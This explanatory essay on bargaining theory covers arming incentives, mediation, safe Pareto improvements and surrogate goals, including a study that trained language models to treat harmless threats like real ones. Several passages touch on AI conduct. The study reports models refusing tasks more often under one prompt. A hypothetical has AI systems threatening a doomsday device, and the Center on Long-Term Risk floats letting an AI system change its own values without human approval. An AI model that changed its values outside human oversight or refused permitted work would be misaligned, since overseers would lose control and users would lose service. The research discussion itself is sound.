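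Flexible agents were also easier to exploit. If the first player would accept either match and the second insists on equal payoffs, they end up with 2 each, and the first player gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had. That is still better than the 0 it would get by being equally stubborn. An agent can limit such losses by accepting only impartial principles. For instance, if the outcomes pay 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, no impartial principle favors the second, so a flexible agent can safely refuse it. But when several principles are reasonable, the agent that accepts fewer of them tends to get its way. Each agent then has a reason to narrow its list before they meet, and if both do, they may have no principle in common.

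## Which ways of settling disputes reduce conflict, and which encourage it?

Two sides with different ideas of fairness can agree in advance on a procedure for settling their disputes. But the procedure also affects what they do before a dispute begins. If it gives the stronger side better terms, both sides have a reason to arm, and a procedure that makes each dispute safer may lead to more dangerous disputes.

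### Dividing the gains

The best-known rule for dividing gains is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, measured relative to what each would get without an agreement. Nash proved that it is the only rule with these four properties: it never selects an outcome when another would be better for both sides, it treats sides in identical positions alike, it doesn't depend on the units in which each side measures its payoffs, and its result doesn't change if options it didn't select are removed.

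Suppose North and South are splitting 10. If both fallbacks are 0, each side gets 5. If North's fallback is 2, North gets the x that maximizes (x − 2)(10 − x), which is 6, and South gets 4. North gains 1 without using its fallback, so it benefits from arming to raise its fallback from 0 to 2 whenever the arms cost less than 1.

South has the same incentive. The table shows what each side ends up with if arms cost 0.5, with North's payoff first.

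| | South doesn't arm | South arms |
|---|---|---|
| **North doesn't arm** | 5, 5 | 4, 5.5 |
| **North arms** | 5.5, 4 | 4.5, 4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides arm, they still split the 10 equally, and each has wasted 0.5.

The main alternative, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. If both fallbacks are 0 but North can use at most 5 of the 10, the Nash solution gives each side 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives North 3⅓ and South 6⅔. But it rewards arming just as much. Without that limit, if North's fallback is 2 and South's is 0, both solutions give North 6 and South 4.

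The sides could remove this reward by agreeing to base the split on the fallbacks they had at an earlier date. North would still accept an equal split after raising its fallback to 2, because 5 is better than 2. The agreement would fail only if North armed so heavily that it expected more than 5 from fighting.

### Deals that no procedure can guarantee

Even if nobody arms, hidden information can prevent worthwhile deals. Suppose South owns a mine that North might buy. The mine is worth between 0 and 10 to each side, and each side knows only its own value. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in cases like this no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

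South can gain by overstating what the mine is worth to it, and North by understating. One way to remove this incentive is to have North pay what the mine is worth to South, and South receive what the mine is worth to North. If those values are 4 and 7, North pays 4 and South receives 7, so someone else has to supply the missing 3. By the theorem, every other procedure that always completes worthwhile trades also runs short of money on average, unless it forces someone to take part.

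Without a subsidy, the two sides could trade at a fixed price of 5 if both want to. Neither then gains by lying, but they miss some worthwhile trades, such as when the mine is worth 6 to South and 9 to North. If all values between 0 and 10 are equally likely, the fixed price captures three quarters of the possible gains from trade.

The theorem assumes that the two valuations are independent and that the sides don't know in advance whether a trade is worthwhile. It also assumes that a given sum of money is worth the same to a side however much it already has. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia show that full efficiency is possible without this last assumption, for instance if the sides are risk-averse enough. They also review earlier research which found that the losses shrink toward zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but this is little help to two rival states.

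The theorem means that a failed negotiation is not good evidence of bad faith. Two sides that follow the best available procedure will still sometimes miss a deal that both would have wanted. A cooperative agent that treated each failure as a betrayal would therefore retaliate against partners who had done nothing wrong.

### What a mediator can do

War differs from the sale of a mine because both sides know that a settlement would save something. They may still fight if they don't know each other's strength. A third party can help, either as an arbitrator, who can enforce a settlement, or as a mediator, who can only propose one. States seldom give anyone the power to arbitrate. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) found in *Mediation and Peace* that states may lose nothing by relying on a mediator instead, as long as the mediator filters what each side learns about the other.

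In their model, two sides dispute a territory worth 1. Suppose each side has a 60 percent chance of being strong and knows only its own strength, and war destroys a fifth of the territory's value. Two equally strong sides each expect 0.4 from war. A strong side beats a weak one 90 percent of the time, so it expects 0.72 and the weak side expects 0.08. Before it knows which kind of opponent it faces, a strong side expects 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.528 from war, so it won't accept an equal split, which would give it only 0.5.

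A third party could ask both sides how strong they are and give a strong side more than a weak one, but weak sides would then claim to be strong. To deter them, the third party sometimes lets the talks fail when both sides claim to be strong, so a weak side that lies risks having to fight a strong one. Even the best procedure therefore allows some wars, because without that risk weak sides would lie.

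In this example, if the sides talk directly, a strong side that learns its opponent is weak won't settle for less than 0.72 of what is in dispute, which is what it expects from war. A mediator who hears each side in private can prevent more wars. When one side is strong and the other weak, the mediator proposes an equal split 21 percent of the time and otherwise proposes 0.72 for the strong side. The mediator also proposes an equal split to some pairs in which both are strong, so a strong side that is offered half can't tell which kind of opponent it faces. It puts the chance that its opponent is weak at 5/16. War would give it 0.72 against a weak opponent and 0.4 against a strong one, so it expects 5/16 × 0.72 + 11/16 × 0.4 = 0.5 from fighting. That is the same as the offer, so it has no reason to refuse.

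Weak sides do better under this arrangement if they tell the truth, so the mediator needs fewer wars to deter lying.

| | Direct talks | Mediator | Arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong side's average share against a weak one | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Chance that two strong sides settle | 13% | 31% | 31% |
| Overall chance of war | 31% | 25% | 25% |

The arbitrator always gives a strong side 0.67 against a weak one and enforces it. The mediator can't settle on 0.67 every time, because the strong side would fight, but it reaches the same average by sometimes proposing 0.72 and sometimes 0.5.

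With these payoffs, the mediator improves on direct talks only if each side's chance of being strong is between about 52 and 69 percent. Above that range, everyone accepts an equal split. Below it, direct talks do just as well. When war is much more destructive, a mediator helps over a wider range.

The mediator must be able to walk away when both sides claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator that always keeps looking for a settlement does no better than direct talks. The hidden information must also be about relative strength. In earlier models where each side hid only its own losses from war, private mediation had no advantage. Henry Kissinger in the Middle East and Jimmy Carter at Camp David met the parties separately, and mediators took part in 46 percent of international crises between 1990 and 2001, but neither fact shows that mediators succeed by filtering information.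 Some mediators are also powerful states that can offer money or make threats.

### Arming in anticipation of talks

The mediator in this model takes each side's strength as given. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) let each side choose its own strength. Each first decides in secret whether to buy arms, which make it strong. The two may then hold talks before each demands a share of the territory. If the demands add up to more than the whole, they fight. Otherwise, each side gets its demand plus half of what is left over.

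Take the same payoffs and suppose that arms cost 0.16. Without talks, a strong side demands 0.72 and a weak side demands 0.28. Two weak sides end up with half each, and only two strong sides go to war. Against a weak opponent, a side gets 0.72 if it has armed and 0.5 if it hasn't, a gain of 0.22. Against a strong opponent, it gets 0.4 from war instead of a 0.28 share, a gain of 0.12. If the opponent arms with probability q, the expected gain from arming is

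0.22(1 − q) + 0.12q = 0.22 − 0.1q.

This equals the cost of 0.16 when q is 0.6. A side does better by arming if its opponent is less likely than that to arm, and worse if its opponent is more likely to. So in equilibrium each side arms 60 percent of the time, and the chance of war is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent.

Suppose direct talks let two strong sides settle one time in eleven. If the sides armed as often as before, the chance of war would fall to about 33 percent. But a strong side that settles with another strong side gets 0.5 instead of 0.4, while weak sides gain nothing from the talks. This makes arming more attractive, so each side arms 66 percent of the time.

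The overall chance of war then rises to about 40 percent, higher than without talks. The risk of fighting another strong side keeps a side from always arming. For arming to remain only just worthwhile, a strong side must face the same 60 percent chance of war as before. There are now more strong sides, and each fights as often as before, so the chance of war is 0.66 × 0.6. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every equilibrium in which talks make peace more likely at each given level of arming.

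Mediation avoids the problem because it gives strong sides no more than they would expect from fighting. Weak sides benefit instead, because mediation sometimes gets them half the territory from a strong opponent.

| | No talks | Direct talks | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each side arms | 60% | 66% | 55% |
| Overall chance of war | 36% | 40% | 27% |
| Each side's expected payoff, after paying for arms | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

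The mediator arrives after the sides have armed, so it tries to get honest answers rather than discourage arming. To do this, it makes sure that a weak side gains nothing by pretending to be strong, which also reduces what a side gains by becoming strong. In this model, even an institution designed to discourage arming could do no better, unless it had money to spend or its own sources of information.

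The result applies to intermediate arming costs, which with these payoffs means a narrow range from about 0.151 to 0.168. Arming also has to be secret, so weapons can't deter anyone. And if the sides are too likely to reach a deal on their own after the mediator quits, the threat of quitting loses its force. As evidence that mediators can make this threat credible, Meirowitz and colleagues cite earlier research and an interview with an experienced mediator at the Council of Europe. The model gives reason for caution about direct talks but doesn't prove that they cause wars. It does show why a procedure shouldn't be judged only by how often it settles disputes, since that record leaves out any arming the parties did because they expected to settle.

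### When outsiders intervene

Outsiders can also affect a dispute by promising aid or selling arms. In 2005 UN members agreed that the world had a responsibility to protect minorities from grave abuses, even if that meant violating a state's sovereignty. Critics worry that groups who expect help will take more risks, as people with insurance sometimes do. Alan Kuperman argued that the expectation of Western intervention contributed to escalation in the former Yugoslavia in this way. Others replied that expected help should change the terms of a settlement, not the chance of war.

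*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models a government facing a challenger, such as a rebel group, that can arm in secret. The government makes one offer, and if the rebels reject it, there is war. Suppose that armed rebels would win 40 percent of the time and war would leave 0.6 of the disputed value, so they expect 0.24 from fighting. Unarmed rebels would win 10 percent of the time and war would leave 0.8, so they expect 0.08. The government can offer 0.24, which the rebels always accept, or 0.08, which they accept only if unarmed. The table shows the results if arms cost 0.08 without intervention.

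| Intervention that both sides expect | Chance that the rebels arm | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 14% |
| Aid that halves the damage from war | 53% | 19% |
| A subsidy that halves the cost of arms | 29% | 7% |
| An embargo that raises the cost of arms by half | 29% | 21% |
| An embargo that more than doubles the cost | 0% | 0% |
| Inspections that reveal the rebels' strength a quarter of the time | 29% | 7% |

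Aid makes war more attractive to armed rebels, so more rebels arm. The expected damage from war still falls, from 0.057 to 0.037, but spending on arms rises from 0.023 to 0.043, so the total loss stays at 0.08. The rebels gain from the aid and the government loses.

A moderate arms embargo can make war more likely. When arms are cheap, the rebels would always arm unless the government made generous offers more often, and generous offers prevent war. A moderate embargo makes arms more expensive, which lets the government make low offers more often. A severe embargo stops the rebels from arming at all. Inspections also lead the government to make more generous offers when it hasn't learned how strong the rebels are. They leave the rebels no better off, so the government gets the gain from fewer wars.

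Selling arms to rebels because of this model would be reckless. Its predictions depend on each side adjusting exactly to what the other does, but a government that underestimated the new weapons would keep making low offers. Help would have none of these effects if nobody expected it when the rebels armed and bargained. But a state that often helps can't count on surprising anyone, so it should consider how its policy affects people who haven't yet decided whether to fight.

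### Agreements between sides with different forecasts

Disagreement about the future can make a deal easier to reach. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider two parties who set up an agent, such as a company or an AI system, to act for them both. They look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, when each party judges by its own forecast.

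If the parties have the same forecasts, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi says that the agent should maximize a weighted sum of their payoffs, with weights that never change. Critch and Russell prove that when forecasts differ, the weights have to change as events unfold. Each party's weight becomes proportional to

its starting weight × the probability its forecast gave to what the agent has observed.

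Suppose two parties start with equal weights. One gives an event a probability of 90 percent, the other gives it 10 percent, and the event happens. Their new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are dividing a cake, and each values half of it at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If they always split it, each gets 20. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. If each were only 60 percent sure, each would expect 18 from the same bet, so splitting the cake would be better. This matches the formula, under which giving Alice the whole cake is best only if her weight is more than twice Bob's.

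A bet of this kind could settle a dispute that no fixed split can. In the earlier case, North and South could find no acceptable split because North put its chance of winning a war at 0.8, while South put North's chance at 0.4. Suppose they disagree just as much about something they can observe without fighting, such as whose economy will grow faster over the next five years. If they agree that the faster-growing side gets the territory, North expects 0.8 and South expects 0.6, compared with 0.7 and 0.5 from war, so both prefer the bet.

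The loser might then fight anyway. Critch and Russell acknowledge that an agreement like this works only if the parties still uphold it once they know who was right. Long agreements are especially fragile because three independent events like the one above would shift the weights to 729 to 1. A guaranteed minimum share would make the loser less likely to break the agreement, though both sides would give up some of what they expected to win.

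The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's forecast and still disagrees. In practice, a party should ask what its rival knows before accepting a bet that the rival is eager to make. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, so the parties have to bargain over them, which gives them another reason to arm first.

Critch wrote the paper mainly to help nations share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones, which would leave each nation less time to make its system safe. The formula could make sharing more attractive to nations with different forecasts, but each would need to trust the system to keep following the formula after the weights had shifted against that nation.

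### Rules for designing a procedure

These results suggest several rules, each of which depends on assumptions that the parties should check.

| Rule | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Base the terms on each side's position before it began to arm | The sides can establish that position, and neither has armed so much that it would rather fight |
| Don't treat a failed negotiation as a betrayal | Each side really is unsure what a deal is worth to the other |
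| Use a mediator who hears each side privately and can walk away | The sides are hiding their strength, and they trust the mediator to keep secrets and to quit when it said it would |
| Consider how a procedure affects arming, as well as how many disputes it settles | The sides know about the procedure when they decide whether to arm |
| Be wary of promising aid that makes war less damaging for everyone | The sides expect the aid and adjust to it |
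| Let terms depend on future events when forecasts differ | Both sides can observe the events, neither can manipulate them, and the loser will accept the result |

Inspections and confidential mediation can work against each other. In the example where arms cost 0.16, if inspections revealed both sides' strength before they bargained, and the sides then always settled, two equally strong sides would get 0.5 each and a strong side would get 0.72 against a weak one. Arming would raise a side's share by 0.22 whatever the other did, which is more than the arms cost, so both would arm. There would be no war, but each side would be left with 0.34, less than with mediation or even with no talks.

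That calculation assumes a single dispute. If the two sides expect to meet again, inspections also let each side make its restraint depend on the other's. A side that arms alone gets 0.72 − 0.16 = 0.56, compared with 0.5 if neither arms and 0.34 if both do. By the grim trigger formula, mutual restraint can last if the discount factor is at least (0.56 − 0.5) / (0.56 − 0.34), or about 0.27. Inspections are therefore much more valuable to sides that use the results to reward restraint than to sides that use them only to bargain.

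## Can conflict be made less costly without agreeing on what is fair?

Each side in a dispute compares a proposed way of settling it with what it expects to get otherwise. If both expect to win, no settlement looks good to both. Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken each get 3 if both swerve and −9 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be worth an average of 3 to each. But a driver who is sure that the other will swerve expects 5 and refuses the toss, and if both are sure, they crash. A driver with doubts also has a reason to hide them, because the other may give way to someone who seems certain.

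A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, however that bargaining would have gone. The coin toss isn't an SPI, because a driver who would have won does worse with it. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) developed the idea for players who have representatives play a game for them. The players trust their representatives' skill but can't put probabilities on what they will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players can jointly change the representatives' instructions so that nobody ends up worse off, whatever the representatives would have done under the old ones.

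### Simulated wars and harmless threats

One kind of SPI is a simulated conflict. The two sides bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and honor the result. In the earlier case, North and South disagree so much about who would win that no split satisfies both. By their own estimates, war is worth 0.7 to North and 0.5 to South. A simulation that both trust is worth 0.8 to North and 0.6 to South, because it does no damage. The bet on economic growth was worth the same, but only because they happened to disagree as much about growth as about the war.

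DiGiovanni and colleagues give a simpler example, a lottery with the same odds as the war. North and South couldn't use one, since they disagree about the odds. A simulation doesn't require them to agree, but it needs accurate information about forces and plans that both would rather hide. The loser must also accept the result when it could still fight. Strength helps in a simulation as it does in a war, so both sides still have a reason to arm. In its 2026 research agenda on SPIs, the Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat as a historical precedent, along with counting coup, in which Plains Indian warriors won honor by touching an enemy in battle. It cautions that both differ from SPIs in important ways.

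Surrogate goals address threats instead. Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggested that an agent adopt an extra, "meaningless" goal to draw threats away from its real goals.

Suppose, as before, that South demands 10 from North and threatens to bombard its port, which would cost North 50 and South 5. If North gives in to the threat half the time, South gains 2.5 on average and North loses 30. Now suppose North commits to responding the same way if South instead threatens to burn 5 of its own money. South still gains 2.5 on average, but North loses only 5, because burning South's money does not harm North.

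South has no reason yet to prefer the harmless threat. North can give it one by giving in just as often when South threatens to burn only 4, which raises South's average gain to 3. If South ignores the surrogate goal and threatens the port anyway, North responds as it would have without the surrogate goal and is no worse off. A policy of never paying, by contrast, can leave North worse off if it fails to deter a threat.

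But North may not know how much each threat would cost South to carry out. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, points out that this makes it hard to deflect threats without also making them more attractive. Suppose North gives in a third of the time and bombardment is equally likely to cost South 4 or 6. South then threatens the port only if the cost is 4. To deflect that threat, North has to respond to a threat to burn slightly less than 4. But South then gains from making this harmless threat even if bombardment would cost it 6, in which case it would otherwise have left North alone. North faces twice as many threats, though its expected loss still falls from about 18 to about 3.

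### A smaller crash

Players can also build a second game with the same structure as the original but better payoffs, instead of inventing a new goal. They first commit to what they will do after each combination of tokens, such as slips of paper marked "dare" or "swerve", and then each player chooses a token. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), an earlier paper by the two researchers who developed the next example, introduced these token games.

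*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds an option to Chicken that lets player 2 concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede on its own, because swerving is better for it whatever player 1 does. But 8 is the largest total payoff available, and the players can share it if they can pay each other.

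| What the players write | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs | What they have committed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only player 1 writes "dare" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 |
| Only player 2 writes "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 |

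Each payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in the token game. This raises −9 to −2, 1 to 3, and 3 to 4, and leaves 5 unchanged.

The formula also leaves the players' incentives unchanged. Compared with swerving, daring against a player who swerves gains 2 in the original game and 1 in the token game. Daring against a player who dares loses 10 in the original and 5 in the token game. Because both differences are halved, a player in either game should dare only if it thinks the chance of the other daring is below one sixth. A player who is sure of winning expects 5 in either game, so it loses nothing by agreeing to the token game. If both players are sure of winning, both dare, and each gets −2 instead of −9.

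The players deliberately keep a 5/12 chance of a real crash. If they agreed to get 4 each whenever both wrote "dare", daring would become the better choice whatever the other player did. Both would dare and get 4, and a player who would have won 5 in the original game would be worse off.

This requires strong commitments. Once both have written "dare", both would like to call off the crash, so the agreement has to bind them even when neither wants to keep it. The argument also assumes that players will play two games with the same structure the same way. That assumption is reasonable for agents that respond only to payoffs, but people may dare more readily when the worst result looks less frightening.

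### Burning, paying and betting

Players can sometimes create a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) by committing to destroy value. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, an outcome worth 4 to player 1 and 0 to player 2 becomes one worth 5 and 0. The players take actions that would give them 5 each, and player 2 then destroys its 5. This leaves player 2 no worse off than in the original game, whereas keeping the 5 would change its incentives. But in two-player games where no token game produces an SPI unless value is destroyed, destroying value can benefit only one of the players.

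Payments between the players are more useful. A token game without payments generally needs an option that nobody would take by default, such as conceding. Payments let the players improve a version of Chicken that has no such option and in which player 1 gets 6 rather than 5 for daring alone. If both dare, player 1 loses 6 with payments instead of 9. Player 2 still loses 9, so again only one side benefits.

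In ordinary Chicken, where each player gets 5 for daring alone, payments don't help, because every outcome except the crash already gives the players the largest possible total of 6. They can still sell an outside bettor a contract that pays 24 if both write "dare". If both do, they avoid the crash, collect their total of 6, and pay the bettor 24. Each is left with −9, as if they had crashed, so their incentives don't change. If the bettor expects each to dare one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the players can split that price whatever happens.

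Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such a contract can create an SPI in almost any game where the players' total payoff varies, as long as someone will pay something for it. The players must not make other commitments before the sale and must not learn the price until they have played, and the bettor must have no influence over them. If no bettor is willing to estimate the odds, two separate pairs of players can swap contracts. These schemes assume that people can transfer value without loss and can afford any payment. That may be realistic for a commercial dispute, but two states that avoid a war cannot hand the lives and cities they save to a bettor.

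To see how often SPIs exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| What the players can commit to | Games with an SPI | Both can gain | Only one can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single agreed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Representatives with different goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0% |
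| A token game | 9.0% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| A token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| A token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 33.0% |

Payments make SPIs about five times as common in token games and roughly triple the average gain in the players' combined payoff, from 0.046 to 0.151. But most of the extra SPIs benefit only one player, so the other has no positive reason to agree. The player who benefits could offer a fee, but would then be worse off in any outcome where the SPI brings it no gain. Payments also raise the share of games in which both players can gain but prefer different SPIs, from 3.2 to 8.4 percent.

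In these games with random payoffs, even the most effective method without outside bettors benefited both players in fewer than one game in seven. Real disputes often leave more room for mutual gain, so this result is only a rough guide to them.

### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat of harm that is equally expensive to carry out. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumors in one version, and in another to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumors would cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless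 threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second used separate prompts to have a model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The last prompt didn't mention surrogate goals, so the model couldn't reason that the threat was harmless and ignore it. The third method was the same, except that a model got extra training in translation. The fourth was fine-tuning, which trained a model directly on examples of the desired responses.

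They usually sampled 20 responses per scenario and measured how often a model gave in. The main test compared the modified model's response to the surrogate threat with the unmodified model's response to the ordinary threat. They also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to check that the models hadn't started trying to save banknotes for their own sake.

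| Method | Match with the response to ordinary threats | Approximate change when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 points, or more than 10 if the model can't reason before answering |
| Three steps, with or without training in translation | Close to the best | 1 to 5 points at most |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused to answer more often, though the similarly capable GPT-4 did not. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method because it doesn't change a model's behavior when it finds no surrogate threat.

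The models are old, and the researchers could fine-tune only GPT-3.5, which they did in April 2024. That model refused so many translations that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write prompts to correct both problems before they could run their tests.

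A more basic limit is that the scenarios fix which threat the model receives. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat two threats alike, but it doesn't test whether a threatener would switch to the harmless one. The threatener would also have to believe that the agent had the surrogate goal. Real targets also have more than two possible responses. A business that expects hostile advertisements might run favorable ones, but it isn't clear what it should do instead when a rival threatens to burn money.

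### Would each side agree?

By definition, an SPI makes nobody worse off if all sides use it, but each side still has to want to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this for players who submit programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program makes the same demands its player would have made anyway. If the other program also renegotiates and their demands clash, each proposes a less harmful outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. Otherwise, both keep their original demands.

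The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems, A and B, negotiating over a successor's values. A demands half of the influence, while B demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. If both can renegotiate, they still make the same demands, but when these clash they agree to struggle for control without the device.

A player loses by adding this feature only if others treat renegotiators more harshly. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain this won't happen. Their reason is that a renegotiator treats anyone who opts out exactly as it would have without the feature, so nobody gains by punishing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this assumption needs more study. An agent that opts out may not examine its opponents that closely, and may simply demand more from any that use SPIs.

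The two sides may also propose different improvements and end up with none. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants choosing among three slots for a meeting between their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 to the one and 3 to the other, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its employer's favorite, there is no meeting and both employers get 0.

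To avoid this, each program can announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and the two choose from the overlap. Each set may depend on the other program. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions about beliefs, a player loses nothing by accepting outcomes that give the other side no more than the other side would get by conceding completely. Such an offer doesn't reward the other side for being stubborn. In the example, both programs would accept the slot worth 1 to each, so neither employer does worse than if its assistant had given in.

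That guarantee is most valuable when conflict is worse than surrender, as it would be if B used its doomsday device. A state that would rather fight than give up all of a disputed territory gains nothing from a promise that it will do no worse than by surrendering. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players can't in general count on more than this guarantee. The Center on Long-Term Risk says their published program should be changed because it offers this fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but the Center hasn't confirmed that it works.

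### When cheaper conflict leads to higher demands

Agents may bargain harder if they expect an SPI to limit the damage. This can matter a lot, as in the earlier example of two agents dividing a prize of 100. Each can lock in a demand for 60 or stay flexible, and each gets 20 if both lock in and fight.

Suppose the agents agree to fight less destructively, so that each gets 35 instead of 20 when both lock in. If q is the chance that the other has locked in, an agent now expects 60 − 25q from locking in and, as before, 50 − 10q from staying flexible. It locks in if q is below two thirds, up from one third. The table shows the equilibrium in which both agents behave alike.

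| | Fighting leaves each with 20 | Fighting leaves each with 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each locks in | 33% | 67% |
| Chance of a fight | 11% | 44% |
| Each agent's expected payoff | 46.7 | 43.3 |

Each fight does less harm, but there are four times as many, and both agents end up worse off. Direct talks increased arming for a similar reason. In Chicken with the option to concede, the token game avoided this problem by improving the other outcomes along with the crash. That isn't possible here, even with payments between the agents, because every outcome except the fight already divides the whole prize. Unless the agents bring in an outside bettor, they need some other assurance that demands won't rise.

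The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two standards that could provide it. Under participation independence, an agent makes the demands it would have made if the other side hadn't joined the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join.

An agent can meet the first standard and fail the second. Suppose an agent in the example thinks there is an even chance that its rival will lock in. If it knew that the rival would refuse the SPI, it would stay flexible. But because it expects the SPI to make a fight milder, it locks in a demand for 60 before finding out whether the rival will join. Its demand is the same whether or not the rival joins, so it satisfies participation independence. However, a rival that refuses the SPI faces a real fight with an opponent that would otherwise have stayed flexible.

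Participation independence ensures that joining an SPI doesn't weaken an agent's bargaining position. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, this condition is enough, given their assumptions about beliefs. The Center leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is also necessary. The example suggests that agents should care about it, at least when they can't be sure everyone will join.

It would also affect when an agent should adopt a surrogate goal. If AI developers give a system its surrogate goal first, the system chooses its demands while it still cares about the threats it may receive. If the developers set the demands first, knowing that the surrogate goal will deflect threats, they have little reason to keep them moderate.

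### Commitments that rule SPIs out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. Its main worry is that early systems, or the people in charge of them, will make commitments that later prevent the use of SPIs. In a commitment race, for example, each side has a reason to lock in its demands before it has thought about how to make a clash less harmful. An agent might also weaken its rivals' reasons to take part in an SPI, for instance by demanding more because it expects one.

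Even a sensible precaution could have this effect. Developers might, for example, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. But the exception would let the system change its own values when nobody could check the decision, and developers may reasonably want more safeguards.

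The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering SPIs, and whether they make clear mistakes when reasoning about SPIs. In its informal experience, models mostly reason poorly about them, even when given a lot of background material. It also wants to give AI companies a list of easy ways to preserve the option of using SPIs, such as including good explanations of them in training data.

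It expresses caution about broader changes to how models bargain, partly because training a model to avoid early commitments could delay the commitments that SPIs need. A surrogate goal, for example, is a commitment that may work only if the agent adopts it before making any others.

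## Does the case for cooperation hold between distant civilizations?

Distance slows reciprocity, because neither news of a betrayal nor the response to it can travel faster than light. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to the Milky Way, is about 2.5 million light-years away. If a civilization there broke an agreement with one in the Milky Way, the victim would learn of it at least 2.5 million years later, and its response would take at least as long to arrive.

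### Reciprocity with a five-million-year delay

With the textbook payoffs, the grim trigger sustains cooperation only if the discount factor between exchanges is at least 0.5. If an exchange takes 5 million years and a civilization discounts the future by a fraction r each year, (1 − r) raised to the power of 5,000,000 must be at least 0.5, so r must be below about 1.4 in 10 million. The table gives the limit for other distances.

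| Distance between the two sides | Time for a signal and a reply | Highest yearly discount that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years (neighboring stars) | 20 years | 3.4% |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 1 in 2,900 |
| 100,000 light-years (across the Milky Way) | 200,000 years | 1 in 290,000 |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 1 in 7.2 million |

Even a civilization that cares equally about all future times has to consider whether the relationship will last. If its partner is as far away as Andromeda, it needs at least an even chance that both sides will still exist and follow the same policies after 5 million years, more than 15 times as long as our species has existed. If there were a one-in-a-million chance each year that either side collapsed, the chance of the relationship lasting that long would be less than 1 percent.

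Starting with small stakes doesn't help much either. The manager who needed about 85 rounds to trust a new worker fully would need 425 million years if each round took 5 million years. Outside our own group of galaxies, the expansion of the universe will eventually carry civilizations so far apart that no signal can cross between them. They would therefore face a known last exchange, from which cooperation can unravel.

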